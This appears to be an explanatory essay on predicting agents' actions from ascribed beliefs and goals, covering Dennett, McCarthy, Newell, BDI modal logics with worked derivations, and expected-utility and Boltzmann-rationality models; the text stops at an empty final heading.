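# Explaining and predicting a system's actions from its beliefs and goals

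## Describing a system by its beliefs and goals

People explain and predict one another's behaviour mostly from beliefs and goals. They might say that a neighbour took an umbrella because she thought it would rain, and that a colleague will leave at five because he wants to catch his train. Philosophers and computer scientists have extended this method to animals, programs and machines, and have tried to state exactly how it works. In outline, an observer who knows what a system believes and wants, and assumes that it acts sensibly on both, can work out what it will do without knowing how it works inside.

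When a driver brakes at a pedestrian crossing, one way to explain her action is to describe what happens in her body. Light from a man at the kerb reaches her retinas, signals travel along her optic nerves to the back of her brain, activity spreads to her motor cortex, and impulses down her spinal cord contract the muscles that move her right foot from the accelerator to the brake. Another way is to say that she believes the man is about to step into the road, wants not to hit him, and believes that pressing the pedal will stop the car in time. Both explanations can be true of the same event, but they require very different evidence. A passenger can give the second after glancing at the kerb, but nobody could give the first in detail without instruments.

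A system is any person, animal, program or device whose actions someone wants to explain, and its state is the condition it is in at a given moment. A mechanistic description explains what the system does in terms of nerves and muscles, circuits, or rules that pair inputs with outputs. A mental description leaves out the mechanism and gives the system's mental attitudes, which are states, such as beliefs, desires, goals and intentions, that are about some state of affairs. The driver's belief about the man at the kerb is a mental attitude, but the tension in her calf is not, because it isn't about anything. Ascription is the act of attributing a mental attitude to a system, whether the person doing so is watching the system or designing it.

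Mental attitudes can be classified by their function. Lecture slides for the textbook *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* group belief and knowledge as information attitudes and put desire among the "pro-attitudes". Ben-Naïm, Longin and Lorini make the same distinction in *Formalisation de systèmes d'agent cognitif, de la confiance, et des émotions*, a survey of logics for specifying artificial agents. In their account, beliefs represent the environment, while desires, goals and preferences represent changes to it that the agent would welcome. A belief can be false, as when an agent believes that the weather is fine and it isn't. An unmet goal is not an error of this kind, and the way to fulfil it is to change the world.

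Beliefs and goals produce actions only in combination. A driver who believes a man is walking into her path will brake if she wants to avoid hitting him, but accelerate if she wants to hit him. If she wants to avoid him but doesn't see him, she will drive on.

### Three stances

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) treats mental description as one of three strategies, which he calls stances, for predicting what an object will do. Someone taking the physical stance finds out what the object is made of and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. A cook does this in a small way when he predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner too long. Physicists take it on faith that this strategy always works in principle (Dennett sets quantum indeterminacy aside), but in practice people often can't get the facts they need.

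The design stance requires far fewer facts. The predictor ignores the object's material, assumes that it has a certain design, and expects it to behave as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by glancing at its face, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. The same method works for hearts, kidneys and the stamens of flowers. It predicts only designed behaviour, however, so Dennett advises going back to physics to predict what an alarm clock full of liquid helium will do.

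When even a system's design is too complicated to be of practical use, a predictor can take the intentional stance, which means treating the system as a rational agent. The predictor works out which beliefs and desires the system ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. For example, Dennett writes that a chess computer will not take the knight because it knows of a line of play in which it would then lose its rook, and it does not want that.

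The predictor works out what a system ought to believe by asking what a rational agent in its position would believe, without opening the system up to look for its beliefs. Dennett gives rules of thumb for this. The predictor ascribes to the system belief in all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience so far has made available to it. He ascribes to people the familiar basic desires, such as survival, comfort and the absence of pain, along with desires for whatever they take to be the best means to those ends. He begins by assuming perfect rationality and revises downwards as the circumstances require. A false belief needs a special explanation, which will consist mainly of true beliefs. For example, a man wrongly believes something because he rightly believes that a clever and apparently honest friend told him so.

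The driver's passenger follows these rules without noticing. The passenger infers that the driver believes the man is there, because she is facing the kerb with her eyes open, he is in plain view, and his safety matters to her. If she doesn't slow down, the passenger will expect an explanation for why she didn't see him, such as low sun or a phone.

Predicting an agent's actions from its beliefs and desires requires the rationality premise, the assumption that the agent acts on them. Dennett adds that an observer can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether the stance succeeds in a given case is an objective fact.

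### Legitimate and useful ascriptions

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist McCarthy (1979) distinguished between when it is legitimate to ascribe beliefs, intentions or wants to a machine and when it is useful. It is *legitimate* when the ascription conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is *useful* when it helps people understand the machine's structure or its past or future behavior, or helps them repair or improve it.

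An ascription can be useful without being legitimate. Suppose the owner of an old boat engine says that it hates damp mornings. A visitor can use the remark to predict when the engine will fail to start. But the remark is hardly legitimate by McCarthy's test, because saying that a person hates damp mornings means that he would avoid them if he could, and nothing like that is true of the engine. An ascription can also be legitimate but of little use. McCarthy allows that machines as simple as thermostats have beliefs, though an engineer who knows the wiring may have little need to refer to them. He holds that ascription is most straightforward when people know the machine's structure and most useful when their knowledge of it is very incomplete.

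In McCarthy's own test case, an annoyed traveller complains that a booking program knows he wants a booking to Boston and can make one for him, but won't. Each verb needs separate justification, because "knows" concerns the information in the program, "can" concerns what is within its power, and "won't" concerns what determines its choices. McCarthy therefore ascribes mental qualities one at a time instead of treating them as a single concept of mind. He refuses in advance to answer critics who would deny a machine any mental quality unless it also does some further thing. He means to be liberal about ascribing some mental qualities to primitive machines while keeping the criteria for any particular quality strict.

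His talk of information also implies that an ascription must rule out some possible states. It has to distinguish the machine's present state from its past or future states, from the state it would be in under other conditions, or from the states of other machines. "The program believes the flight is full" meets this requirement if the program could also have been in a state that warranted the opposite ascription, but not if we would ascribe the belief whatever the program was doing.

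McCarthy also tried to state exactly what makes an ascription of belief correct. If we know a machine's structure, we can write down a relation *B*(*s*, *p*), read as "when the machine is in state *s*, it believes the sentence *p*". Any number of such relations are possible, most of them silly. A general definition covering every machine would be better, but McCarthy thought that no definition of this simple form could do that. He therefore proposed a condition on the relations themselves, β(*W*, *M*, *B*), which asserts that *B* is a good notion of belief for the machine *M* in the world *W*. "Good" here means that the beliefs *B* ascribes to the machine agree with our ideas of what it would believe; the beliefs need not be true. That leaves a great deal to "our ideas", and McCarthy conceded that the paper was exploratory and its axioms only illustrative. The form of the proposal still matters,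 because it judges a whole scheme of ascription against a machine and its surroundings rather than judging each belief separately.

Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence research, reached a similar position from the engineering side in a presidential address of August 1980, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1982 as *The Knowledge Level*. Engineers already describe the same computer at several levels, from electronic devices through logic circuits up to programs and their symbols. Newell proposed another level directly above the program. At this "knowledge level", the system is an agent with knowledge, goals and a body that can perform certain actions. Its behaviour follows a single law, which is that if the agent knows one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. The description omits how the agent stores or searches its knowledge,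 and Newell meant it to predict behaviour without those facts. He called the level a radical approximation which often fails. He also thought that he and Dennett were describing the same class of systems, though he considered the level a property of the system itself rather than of how an observer views it.

### Cognitive agents

Ben-Naïm and colleagues define a cognitive-agent system as one whose behaviour is predictable from the mental attitudes that people ascribe to it. Such an agent can represent its environment and how it would like that environment to be, and can reason from both to act and change it. A logic for describing such an agent therefore needs ways to express belief or knowledge and desires or goals, as well as some treatment of action and time.

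The abstract of their chapter gives another definition, in which a cognitive agent is one whose *design* rests on properties that people usually attribute to human beings. *Formalization of Cognitive-Agent Systems, Trust, and Emotions* (2020), the English version of the chapter, contrasts such agents with merely reactive ones. This definition concerns where the designer got her ideas, while predictability from ascribed attitudes concerns what an observer can do with the finished system. A program could be predictable in this way with nothing in its code that anyone would label a belief. The predictability definition is more useful because it can be checked against behaviour.

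Describing a system by its beliefs and goals leaves open which attitudes to ascribe, and the choice depends on the world the agent has to operate in. Ben-Naïm and colleagues give the example of sincerity: it would be a poor idea to assume that an agent is sincere if it has to play poker, or insincere if its task is to pass on weather observations. To be rational in their broad sense, an agent only has to avoid contradiction, which means that it does not believe a thing and its opposite at once and that it acts in accordance with the goals it has set itself.

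They then claim that once an observer has fixed the agent's properties, its action follows mathematically from those properties and from what the agent knows. This is correct, but it guarantees only that the action follows from the ascribed attitudes, not that the observer has ascribed the right ones. If the observer ascribes to the driver the belief that the man is waiting for a bus, it follows just as rigorously that she drives on.

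In the same passage, however, they write that one sure advantage of cognitive systems is that one can describe almost anything with them, even functional objects ("même des objets fonctionnels"), which are artefacts with a fixed use. This is convenient for someone who wants one notation for every component of a design, but it is a worry for someone who wants to tell agents from other things. If a mental description would fit nearly anything, an observer who finds that it fits some object has learned very little about that object.

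### Prediction and explanation

Predicting an action means saying what will happen, and explaining it means saying why it happened. Either can be done without the other, though this is easy to overlook when a passenger says "she'll brake, she's seen him" and does both at once.

McCarthy gives an example of explanation without prediction. A ski pupil falls. One instructor says that he would have stayed up if he had bent his knees in the turn, and another blames his failure to put his weight on the downhill ski. After watching a film of the fall, they agree that the knees were to blame. They have settled a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if one thing had been different. McCarthy argues that they could settle it because they share a theory of skiing in which one factor can vary while the others stay fixed. He illustrates this with a toy theory in which a quantity *u* depends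 on three others, *u* = *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*), with *f*(1, 1, 1) = 3 and *f*(2, 1, 1) = 5. If all three now equal 1, the sentence "if *x* were 2, *u* would be 5" is true within the theory. In the world, changing *x* might also change *y*, and the sentence could then be false.

He likewise counts a machine's output as a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. By the same reasoning, if the driver would have driven on had she thought the man was waiting for a bus, then she braked *because* she thought he was about to step out.

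It is also possible to predict actions without explaining them. Dennett imagines that astrology worked for certain people, so that an algorithm could forecast their actions from their dates of birth. Someone could use the algorithm with confidence without knowing why it worked, and the astrologers might not know either. In a more elaborate case, which grew out of an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick, Dennett imagines Martians who are superb physicists. They watch a stockbroker about to order 500 shares of General Motors and calculate from the motions of particles exactly how his fingers will move on the telephone dial. But they miss a real pattern in what they predict unless they also see that countless other finger movements, or a different broker, would have had the same effect on the market.

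Predictions from the intentional stance are cruder than the Martians'. In a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit, and it may be impossible to predict from the stance which of those the player will choose. But its predictions require little detailed information. In another of Dennett's examples, someone overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone as she learns that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss and asks him to pick up some wine. The eavesdropper can predict that a car will pull into the drive and two people will get out with a bottle in a bag, without knowing anything about the route or the traffic.

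Ben-Naïm and colleagues conflate explanation with prediction when they credit cognitive systems with strong explanatory power because the action follows mathematically from the ascribed beliefs and goals. If the action follows from them, someone who knew them beforehand could have predicted it, but that does not yet show why the action took place. Many recent cars can brake by themselves when a pedestrian steps out. If a driver's car did so a moment before her foot reached the pedal, her beliefs and wishes would still entail that she brakes, but they would not be the reason the car stopped.

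## Deriving an action in a logic of belief, goal and ability

In elementary logic, the truth of a compound sentence depends only on the truth of its parts. For example, "It is raining and the road is wet" is true exactly when both halves are true. Sentences about beliefs and goals don't work this way, since someone can believe that it is raining whether or not it is. To check that an agent's action follows mathematically from its attitudes, we therefore need a logic with exact rules for "believes", "intends" and "is able to". BDI logics, named after belief, desire and intention, have such rules, and most of them are based on the idea of a possible world.

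### Possible worlds

A possible world is a complete way that things might be. *Formal Methods in DAI*, a textbook chapter by Singh, Rao and Georgeff on logics for software agents, usually treats a world as a state of affairs at one moment, and sometimes as a whole history. An accessibility relation connects the worlds and is easiest to picture as a set of arrows, each leading from one world to another. A sentence is *necessary* at a world if it is true at every world that the arrows from there lead to, and *possible* if it is true at one or more of them.

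The same machinery has many uses, depending on what the arrows stand for. In a logic of belief, the arrows from a world lead to all the worlds that the agent in that world thinks might be the real one. The agent believes a sentence if it is true in all of those worlds.

Ben-Naïm and colleagues illustrate this with a card game. Marie, Paul and Alice each take one of three cards, numbered 1 to 3, and look only at their own. The cards can be dealt in six ways, so there are six worlds. In the actual world Marie has card 1, Paul has 2 and Alice has 3. Marie considers possible only the two deals in which she has card 1, so her arrows lead to those two. She holds card 1 in both, and therefore believes that she holds it. Paul has card 2 in one and card 3 in the other, so she has no belief about which he has. Someone then announces that Alice's card is odd. This eliminates both deals in which Alice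 has card 2, including the one Marie had thought possible, so she now believes the true deal. Paul's and Alice's beliefs about the deal don't change, because Alice's card was odd in every deal that either of them thought possible.

The actual world need not be among those the agent considers possible. If it isn't, some of the agent's beliefs are false.

Most logicians who work on belief use a system called KD45, whose name lists its axioms. Under K, an agent who believes *p*, and believes that *p* implies *q*, also believes *q*. Under D, an agent never believes both *p* and not-*p*. Under 4, an agent who believes something believes that it believes it, and under 5, an agent who doesn't believe something believes that it doesn't. Under a further rule, agents believe every theorem of the logic. D, 4 and 5 each correspond to a property of the arrows. D, for example, holds if every world has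 at least one arrow leaving it, because an agent with contradictory beliefs would need *p* to be both true and false in the world the arrow leads to. KD45 omits the axiom that whatever an agent believes is true. Adding it would turn the system into a logic of knowledge.

### Operators for goals and actions

Ben-Naïm and colleagues add operators for goals and actions, which work the same way but use different arrows. In the notation below, *i* and *j* are agents, *a* is an action and *p* is any sentence.

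- Bel(*i*, *p*): *i* believes that *p*.
- Choice(*i*, *p*): *i* has chosen *p* as a goal. Here the arrows lead to the worlds that *i* prefers, and *p* is true in all of them.
- After(*j*, *a*, *p*): *p* will be true after every possible performance of *a* by *j*.
- Does(*j*, *a*, *p*): *j* is about to do *a*, and *p* will be true afterwards.

After describes only what would happen if *j* did the action. *Trust and Norms in the Context of Computer Security* (Lorini and Demolombe, 2008) adds Does to the logic of action, to describe what *j* is actually going to do. A goal for the future, Goal(*i*, *p*), means that *i* chooses that *p* be true eventually.

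Two definitions then give ability and intention:

- Capable(*j*, *a*) = not After(*j*, *a*, false)
- Intend(*j*, *a*) = Choice(*j*, Does(*j*, *a*, true))

Under the first definition, an agent is capable of an action if it could perform it now. "False" stands for a sentence that is true in no world, such as "it is raining and it isn't", so it can be true after every possible performance of an action only if there are no possible performances. The definition negates this condition, so at least one performance must be possible. Under the second definition, an agent intends an action if it performs that action in every world it prefers. "True" stands for a sentence that is true in every world, so it places no condition on the action's result.

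Both definitions concern the present moment. A seller who means to post a parcel some day has a future-directed intention, which requires a different formula. He could hold that intention for years without posting anything.

### The parcel

Ben-Naïm and colleagues use the example of a buyer who trusts a seller to send her a product. Suppose she has placed an order and the seller is standing at the post office counter with the parcel.

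1. Intend(seller, send). The seller intends to send the parcel.
2. Capable(seller, send). He is able to send it.
3. If Intend(*j*, *a*) and Capable(*j*, *a*), then Does(*j*, *a*, true). An agent does what it intends and is able to do.
4. Does(seller, send, true). From 1, 2 and 3, the seller sends the parcel.
5. After(seller, send, the buyer has the parcel). After every possible sending, the buyer has it.
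6. Does(seller, send, the buyer has the parcel). This follows from 4 and 5, because the actual outcome of an action is one of its possible outcomes.
7. Eventually, the buyer has the parcel.

Several of these lines depend on ordinary facts about the world, some of which Herzig, Lorini and colleagues list in *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation*. The seller can send the product only if he is not ill and has some address for the buyer, even a wrong one. Sending it will get it to her only if the address is right and the postal service is not on strike. His intention may depend on his belief that she has paid and can prove it, or that he could be punished for not delivering.

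Line 3 is the rationality premise. It doesn't appear in Ben-Naïm and colleagues' list of basic operators, but it is an axiom in the paper from which they take their analysis of trust, Herzig, Lorini and colleagues (2010), in *A logic of trust and reputation*. In the notation used here, the axiom is:

(Choice(*i*, Does(*i*, *a*, true)) and not After(*i*, *a*, false)) → Does(*i*, *a*, true)

Substituting the two definitions into this gives line 3. In terms of worlds, if an agent could do *a* in this world, and does *a* in every world it prefers, then it does *a* in this world.

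Without this axiom the derivation stops at line 2. Imagine that the seller could hand over the parcel, that the buyer would certainly receive it if he did, and that he hands it over in every world he prefers. In the actual world, however, he stands at the counter and does nothing. Lines 1, 2 and 5 are all true of him, and line 4 is false. The meanings of the operators don't rule this out, because one set of arrows leads to the worlds he prefers, another leads to the possible results of sending, and neither determines what he does next. (Philosophers disagree about whether the premise is a generalisation about agents or part of what "intends" means.)

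The axiom is also stronger than it looks, because the definition of ability is weak. By that definition, a novice at darts is capable of hitting the bullseye with her next throw, because there is a possible performance in which she hits it. If she intends to hit it, the axiom entails that she will. In the *Prolegomena*, Herzig and colleagues write more cautiously that intention and capability together entail that an agent will perform the action, or at least attempt to. But line 4 doesn't follow from an attempt alone, and neither does the parcel reaching the buyer. In *A logic of intention and attempt*, Lorini and Herzig (2008) give attempts a central role between intention and action. Line 3 as it stands is therefore suitable only for actions that the agent can be relied on to complete, such as handing a parcel across a counter.

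*A logic of trust and reputation* also contains the converse axiom, that an agent intends everything it does. If the seller knocks a vase off the counter with his elbow, the axiom implies that this was either intentional or not one of his actions. We can predict the parcel's arrival without the converse axiom, but an observer who sees the seller post a parcel and concludes that he meant to relies on something like it.

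### From a goal to an intention

The derivation began with an intention to do one particular thing. An observer is more likely to know what an agent wants, and would like a rule such as this:

If Goal(*j*, *p*), Capable(*j*, *a*) and After(*j*, *a*, *p*), then Intend(*j*, *a*).

The rule is invalid, even for an agent that always does what it intends. Suppose the seller wants the buyer to have the parcel and could post it, give it to a courier or drive it over himself. Any of these would work, so under the rule he would intend to do all three. He may also have a goal that posting it would frustrate, such as spending no more money today.

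An agent may also not know that an action would achieve his goal. Herzig and colleagues point out that a thief has the power to open a safe only if he knows the combination. Suppose the combination is 4-7-1 and the thief doesn't know it. He wants the safe open, his fingers can dial 4-7-1, and dialling 4-7-1 would open it. All three conditions of the rule are met, yet he has no reason to dial that number instead of any other.

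We could amend the rule to require that the agent believe the action is possible and would work. This solves the thief's case but not the seller's, because the seller already knows that he has three ways to deliver the parcel. Newell's law, on which an agent selects an action that it knows will lead to one of its goals, has the same problem. *Temporal Analysis of the Dynamics of Beliefs, Desires, and Intentions* (Jonker, Treur and de Vries, 2002) gets from desire to intention by requiring that the agent also believe some "additional reason" for the particular action. This condition makes the step valid, but the observer still has to find out what the reason is for each action.

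### Persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque took a different approach in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), the work on which later BDI logics build. They defined intention as a kind of commitment, and tried to show that an agent's commitments eventually come true. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, a master's thesis that restates and revises their theory, sets out the definitions. An agent has a *persistent goal* that *p* if:

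- it has the goal that *p* be false now and true later;
- it believes that *p* is false now; and
- it will not drop this goal until it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.

To intend an action is to have a persistent goal of having done it immediately after believing that one was about to do it. The clause about belief excludes doing the action by accident.

Cohen and Levesque then proved a theorem which they called "From persistence to eventualities". It states that *p* will eventually be true if the agent meets the following conditions:

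- it has a persistent goal that *p*;
- it is always competent about *p*, meaning that it never believes *p* when *p* is false; and
- it will not come to believe that *p* will never be true before it drops the goal.

The proof also assumes "no infinite persistence", which means that every agent eventually stops having the goal that *p* be true later. So the agent drops the goal at some time. Since the goal is persistent, the agent must first have come to believe that *p* is true or that it never will be. The last condition rules out the belief that it never will be, so the agent believes that *p* is true. Since the agent is competent about *p*, *p* is true.

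This theorem derives a fact about the world from a state of mind, and Munindar Singh, who co-wrote *Formal Methods in DAI*, thought it was too strong. In an example that Creel quotes, Singh supposes that he has a persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. Singh never comes to believe that Kohl won't get there, and he would believe that Kohl was at the summit only if it were true. The theorem then implies that Kohl will get there, although neither of them tries to bring it about and Kohl doesn't know that anyone wants him to.

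The proof is valid, so the problem must be in the assumptions. If Kohl never climbs Everest, Singh must still drop his goal eventually. He can do so only if he believes that Kohl has reached the summit, which his competence rules out, or that Kohl never will, which by hypothesis he doesn't believe. Singh can therefore meet all the conditions only if Kohl reaches the summit. An observer can't know that Singh meets them without already knowing that Kohl succeeds, which makes the theorem nearly useless for prediction. The theorem also has no premise about what the agent can do, whereas the parcel derivation has one in line 2. Singh similarly argues that Cohen and Levesque failed to exclude endless procrastination, and that they needed a "fairness" assumption that an agent who keeps trying to do something will eventually succeed.

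Singh also showed that in their theory an agent can't intend to repeat an action it has just completed, because a persistent goal requires the agent to believe that the goal is currently false. Creel gives the example of a farmer who has just grown alfalfa and would like to grow it again. He believes he has just grown it, so he can't have a persistent goal of having grown it. Creel's solution is to build the expected outcome into the intention. The farmer plants alfalfa for next season's yield, which he doesn't have yet.

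Rao and Georgeff (1991) avoided such problems by treating intention as a primitive operator rather than defining it. It has its own arrows, alongside those for belief and goals. Creel correctly classes intention in this work as primitive, although Ben-Naïm and colleagues write that it is not. Time branches in Rao and Georgeff's logic, so each moment can have several possible futures. Separate commitment strategies determine how intentions persist. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes the intention has been achieved. A single-minded agent also drops the intention if it stops believing that achieving it is possible, and an open-minded agent drops it if it no longer has the goal.

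Creel prefers to define intention from belief and goal because every additional operator complicates the logic. However, any flaw in the definition, such as the one in the farmer example, is then a flaw in the theory of intention. A primitive intention has only the properties that the axioms give it, which avoids unexpected consequences of a definition, but its connection with action must then be an axiom too. Rao and Georgeff therefore assume that if an agent intends to do a basic action next, it does so, which is the rationality premise without the condition about ability.

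### Idealised agents

Critics of these logics object that no real agent satisfies the axioms. The best-known objection concerns *logical omniscience*. Axiom K and the rule that agents believe every theorem imply that an agent immediately believes all the logical consequences of its beliefs, however long the proof. Anyone who believed the rules of chess would therefore know whether White can force a win. Ben-Naïm and colleagues reply that this is an idealisation rather than an absurdity, and that it isn't necessarily counter-intuitive for an artificial agent.

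The reply is reasonable when the consequences are easy to derive. A buyer who accepts the premises of the parcel derivation will very probably see that her parcel is coming. The reply is much less convincing for chess, even when the player is a program, because programs run out of time too. An observer should ascribe to an agent only the consequences it has had the time and means to work out, and KD45 gives the observer no way to identify them.

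Goals raise a similar problem. Suppose the seller believes that he will have to queue if he posts the parcel today, and he chooses to post it anyway. He expects to queue, but he doesn't intend to, and if he finds the post office empty he won't wait for a queue to form. A logic that implies that he intends to queue has what its critics call the *side-effect problem*.

Cohen and Levesque's goals have this problem because their agent can prefer only worlds that it believes possible. If the seller believes that posting the parcel means queueing, he queues in every world he thinks possible in which he posts it, so queueing is one of his goals. Everything else he believes is also one of his goals, so if he believes that it is raining, that is a goal too. Cohen and Levesque answer that intentions are *persistent* goals, and the seller's goal of queueing need not persist. If he learns that there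 is no queue today, or that he can't post the parcel after all, he will drop that goal without believing that he has queued or that he never will. Creel judges that this solves the problem in many cases but not in all, as Cohen and Levesque admitted.

*A logic of trust and reputation* has the weaker requirement that at least one of the worlds the agent prefers is among those it believes possible. The seller can then choose to post the parcel without choosing to queue, but he can't choose to post it and not queue while still believing that posting means queueing. This is much closer to how people talk about intention. Some oddities remain because chosen goals still extend to their logical consequences. If the seller chooses that the parcel be posted, he also chooses that it be posted or burnt. Every agent also trivially has the goal that things which can't be false be true eventually. In the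 *Prolegomena*, Herzig and colleagues note that one can exclude such empty goals by requiring that the agent not already believe what it has as a goal.

Under the axioms for Choice, an agent also cannot choose both *p* and not-*p*, though people often want incompatible things. Ben-Naïm and colleagues reply that chosen goals are what remain after the agent resolves the conflicts among its desires and its ideals (requirements it imposes on itself) and discards whatever is impossible. In their example, someone who believes that taxes are compulsory in France and identifies as a French citizen requires himself to pay them, but he may also want to keep the money. The logic applies to him only after he has chosen between the two.

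This saves the axiom, but it leaves out how an agent chooses between conflicting desires, which is what an observer most needs to know. Two people with the same desire to keep their money and the same respect for the law might choose differently, and the logic can't predict which of them will pay. Ben-Naïm and colleagues call the origin of goals a difficult question that few have studied. They also treat each goal as something an agent either has or lacks. But preferences are generally ranked, and to predict which of two will prevail, an observer has to know how strong each one is.

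### Reasoning about attitudes and forming them

The parcel derivation is about the seller, but he need not go through it himself. The buyer might well do so. On Ben-Naïm and colleagues' definition, she trusts him to send the parcel if she has the goal of possessing it and believes that he can send it (line 2), that his sending it will get it to her (line 5), and that he intends to send it (line 1). She also believes line 3, since it is an axiom, so by axiom K she believes that the parcel will arrive. Every step takes place within her beliefs, so if she is wrong about his intention, she will still expect the parcel even though it won't come.

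The seller, by contrast, forms the intention to send the parcel when he decides what to do, rather than discovering that he has it and inferring that he will act. *Reasoning in versus about attitudes* argues that logic can model how someone discovers attitudes, usually another person's, but that there are principled obstacles to using it to model how agents form their own. Beliefs are an exception, because people can form new ones by following what their existing beliefs entail. From "the post office closes at noon on Saturdays" and "today is Saturday", the seller can conclude that it closes at noon today. But his goal that the buyer have the parcel and his belief that she will have it if he uses the courier don't entail "I will use the courier", so he has to form that intention by deciding.

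Singh, Rao and Georgeff draw a practical version of the same distinction for software agents, between the logic an agent reasons with and the logic its designer uses to specify the agent and verify its behaviour. An agent that must react in real time needs a language it can compute with quickly, while a designer needs one expressive enough to describe everything the agent might do, so a single language generally can't do both well. Creel puts Cohen and Levesque's theory on the designer's side. They offered it as a specification for artificial agents, and did not mean agents to use it to reason about their own minds or anyone else's. When Ben-Naïm and colleagues wrote their chapter, programming platforms for BDI agents, such as Jason and 2APL, used only part of the logic's expressive power and did not use theorem provers.

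Jonker and colleagues wrote their theory for an observer, and they don't assume that the agent has internal states corresponding to the attitudes ascribed to it. They identify each attitude by what the agent has observed or heard beforehand and what it does afterwards. In one of their examples, a manager has an employee who is usually cooperative but sometimes tries to get out of a task. She notices that his desire to avoid a task arises when someone asks him to do it urgently and without warning. The desire becomes an intention if he believes that his colleagues are capable of the task and have time for it, and he acts on the intention if he believes that his own diary is full.

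The manager can use this pattern to predict when he will refuse and to prevent the refusal. If she knows a last-minute task may come up, she can warn him in advance so that he doesn't form the desire to avoid it. She can also tell him that the task needs his particular expertise, so that he no longer believes a colleague could do it.

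## Deriving an action from probabilities and utilities

An observer who knows only that the seller wants his buyer to have her parcel can't tell whether he will post it, send it by courier or drive it over himself. If the observer also knows how likely the seller thinks each method is to work, and how much he minds the cost of each, the observer can calculate which one he will choose. Decision theory makes this calculation possible by replacing beliefs with probabilities and goals with utilities.

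A probability here is a degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident the agent is that something is true. Some theorists use objective chances instead, but a prediction of what someone will do should use her own degrees of belief, because she won't act on a forecast she hasn't heard.

A utility is a number that measures how much an agent prefers an outcome to the alternatives. It is not an amount of money, and it can reflect concern for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* repeats Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 example of a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning 20,000 ducats. Paying 9,000 ducats for the ticket can be sensible for a rich man but not for a pauper. The ticket gives both men the same chances of the same sums, so the sums must have different utilities for them.

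The expected utility of an action *A* is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with their probabilities as weights:

EU(*A*) = Σ *P*(*o* if *A*) × *U*(*o*)

The sum runs over every outcome *o*. The rationality premise is now that the agent takes the available action with the highest expected utility. This determines a single action unless two or more tie for the highest.

### The umbrella

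Suppose a woman is about to go out and thinks the probability of rain is 0.4. Carrying her umbrella has a utility of 7 in any weather, because it keeps her dry but is a nuisance. Leaving it at home has a utility of 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains.

- EU(carry) = 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 7 = 7
- EU(leave) = 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6

She therefore carries the umbrella. If the probability of rain is *p*, leaving it is worth 10 × (1 − *p*), which equals the value of carrying it, 7, when *p* is 0.3. She carries it when *p* is above 0.3 and leaves it when *p* is below. To predict her action, an observer only needs to know which side of 0.3 her degree of belief falls on. A logic of belief would describe her in the same way at 0.4 and at 0.2, since in both cases she believes neither that it will rain nor that it won't.

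The observer does need more than her ranking of the outcomes. If carrying the umbrella were worth 5 instead of 7, she would still rank dry and unencumbered first, dry with an umbrella second and wet last, but at a rain probability of 0.4 she would leave it at home. The sizes of the gaps matter. The unit and the zero point don't, so doubling every utility or adding 3 to each leaves the prediction unchanged. (Representation theorems run the other way, from a consistent set of preferences to the numbers.)

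The meaning of "if *A*" in the formula is disputed, and Newcomb's problem shows the difference between two readings. A predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time has put $1 million in a closed box if she predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that he would also take an open box containing $1,000. On the evidential reading, taking only the closed box has the higher expected utility, because doing so is evidence that the million is there. On the causal reading, taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more, because the contents are already settled. Two agents with the same beliefs and utilities would therefore act differently if they followed different versions of the rationality premise. Both versions give the same answer about the umbrella, because carrying one neither causes rain nor is evidence of it.

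### Allowing for error

People sometimes leave an umbrella behind when their own beliefs and preferences favour taking it. If the premise is that an agent always does the best action, one such day refutes the description. The softmax rule, or Boltzmann rationality, makes better actions only more probable:

*P*(*a*) = exp(*b* × EU(*a*)) / Σ exp(*b* × EU(*a*′))

The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions, so the probabilities add up to 1. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, an agent with *b* = 0 chooses completely at random, and as *b* grows towards infinity, the agent gets closer to always choosing the best action.

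At *b* = 1 and a rain probability of 0.4, the woman carries her umbrella with probability *e*⁷/(*e*⁷ + *e*⁶), or about 0.73. At *b* = 5 that probability rises to 0.99. Errors are less likely when they would lose more expected utility. If she thinks the probability of rain is 0.9, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of only 1, and she carries it with probability 0.998 even at *b* = 1.

Many other formulas would also favour better actions. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives this one from a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this condition, the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their utilities, and not on which other actions are available. Suppose the best of three actions is better than the second by *d*₁, and the second is better than the worst by *d*₂. The ratio for the whole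 gap, *d*₁ + *d*₂, must then be the product of the ratios for *d*₁ and *d*₂. If better actions are also more probable, only an exponential function has this property. The argument needs at least three actions, so it doesn't establish the softmax rule for someone with only two options, such as taking an umbrella or leaving it.

The condition fails when some options are near-duplicates. At *b* = 1, adding a second, identical umbrella to the woman's hall raises the rule's probability that she carries one from 0.73 to 0.84, though nothing relevant has changed. Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem. They can avoid it by grouping similar options and modeling the agent as choosing a group first, but then the observer has to decide which options are similar.

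An observer can infer only the product of *b* and the scale of the utilities from someone's choices, because multiplying every utility by ten and dividing *b* by ten gives the same probabilities. A more serious limitation is that the rule always makes the best action the most probable one, so it can't describe a person who leaves her umbrella at home on most of the days when she would do better to take it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* concludes that this kind of random error doesn't cover all the ways people fail to act optimally.

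### Sequences of actions

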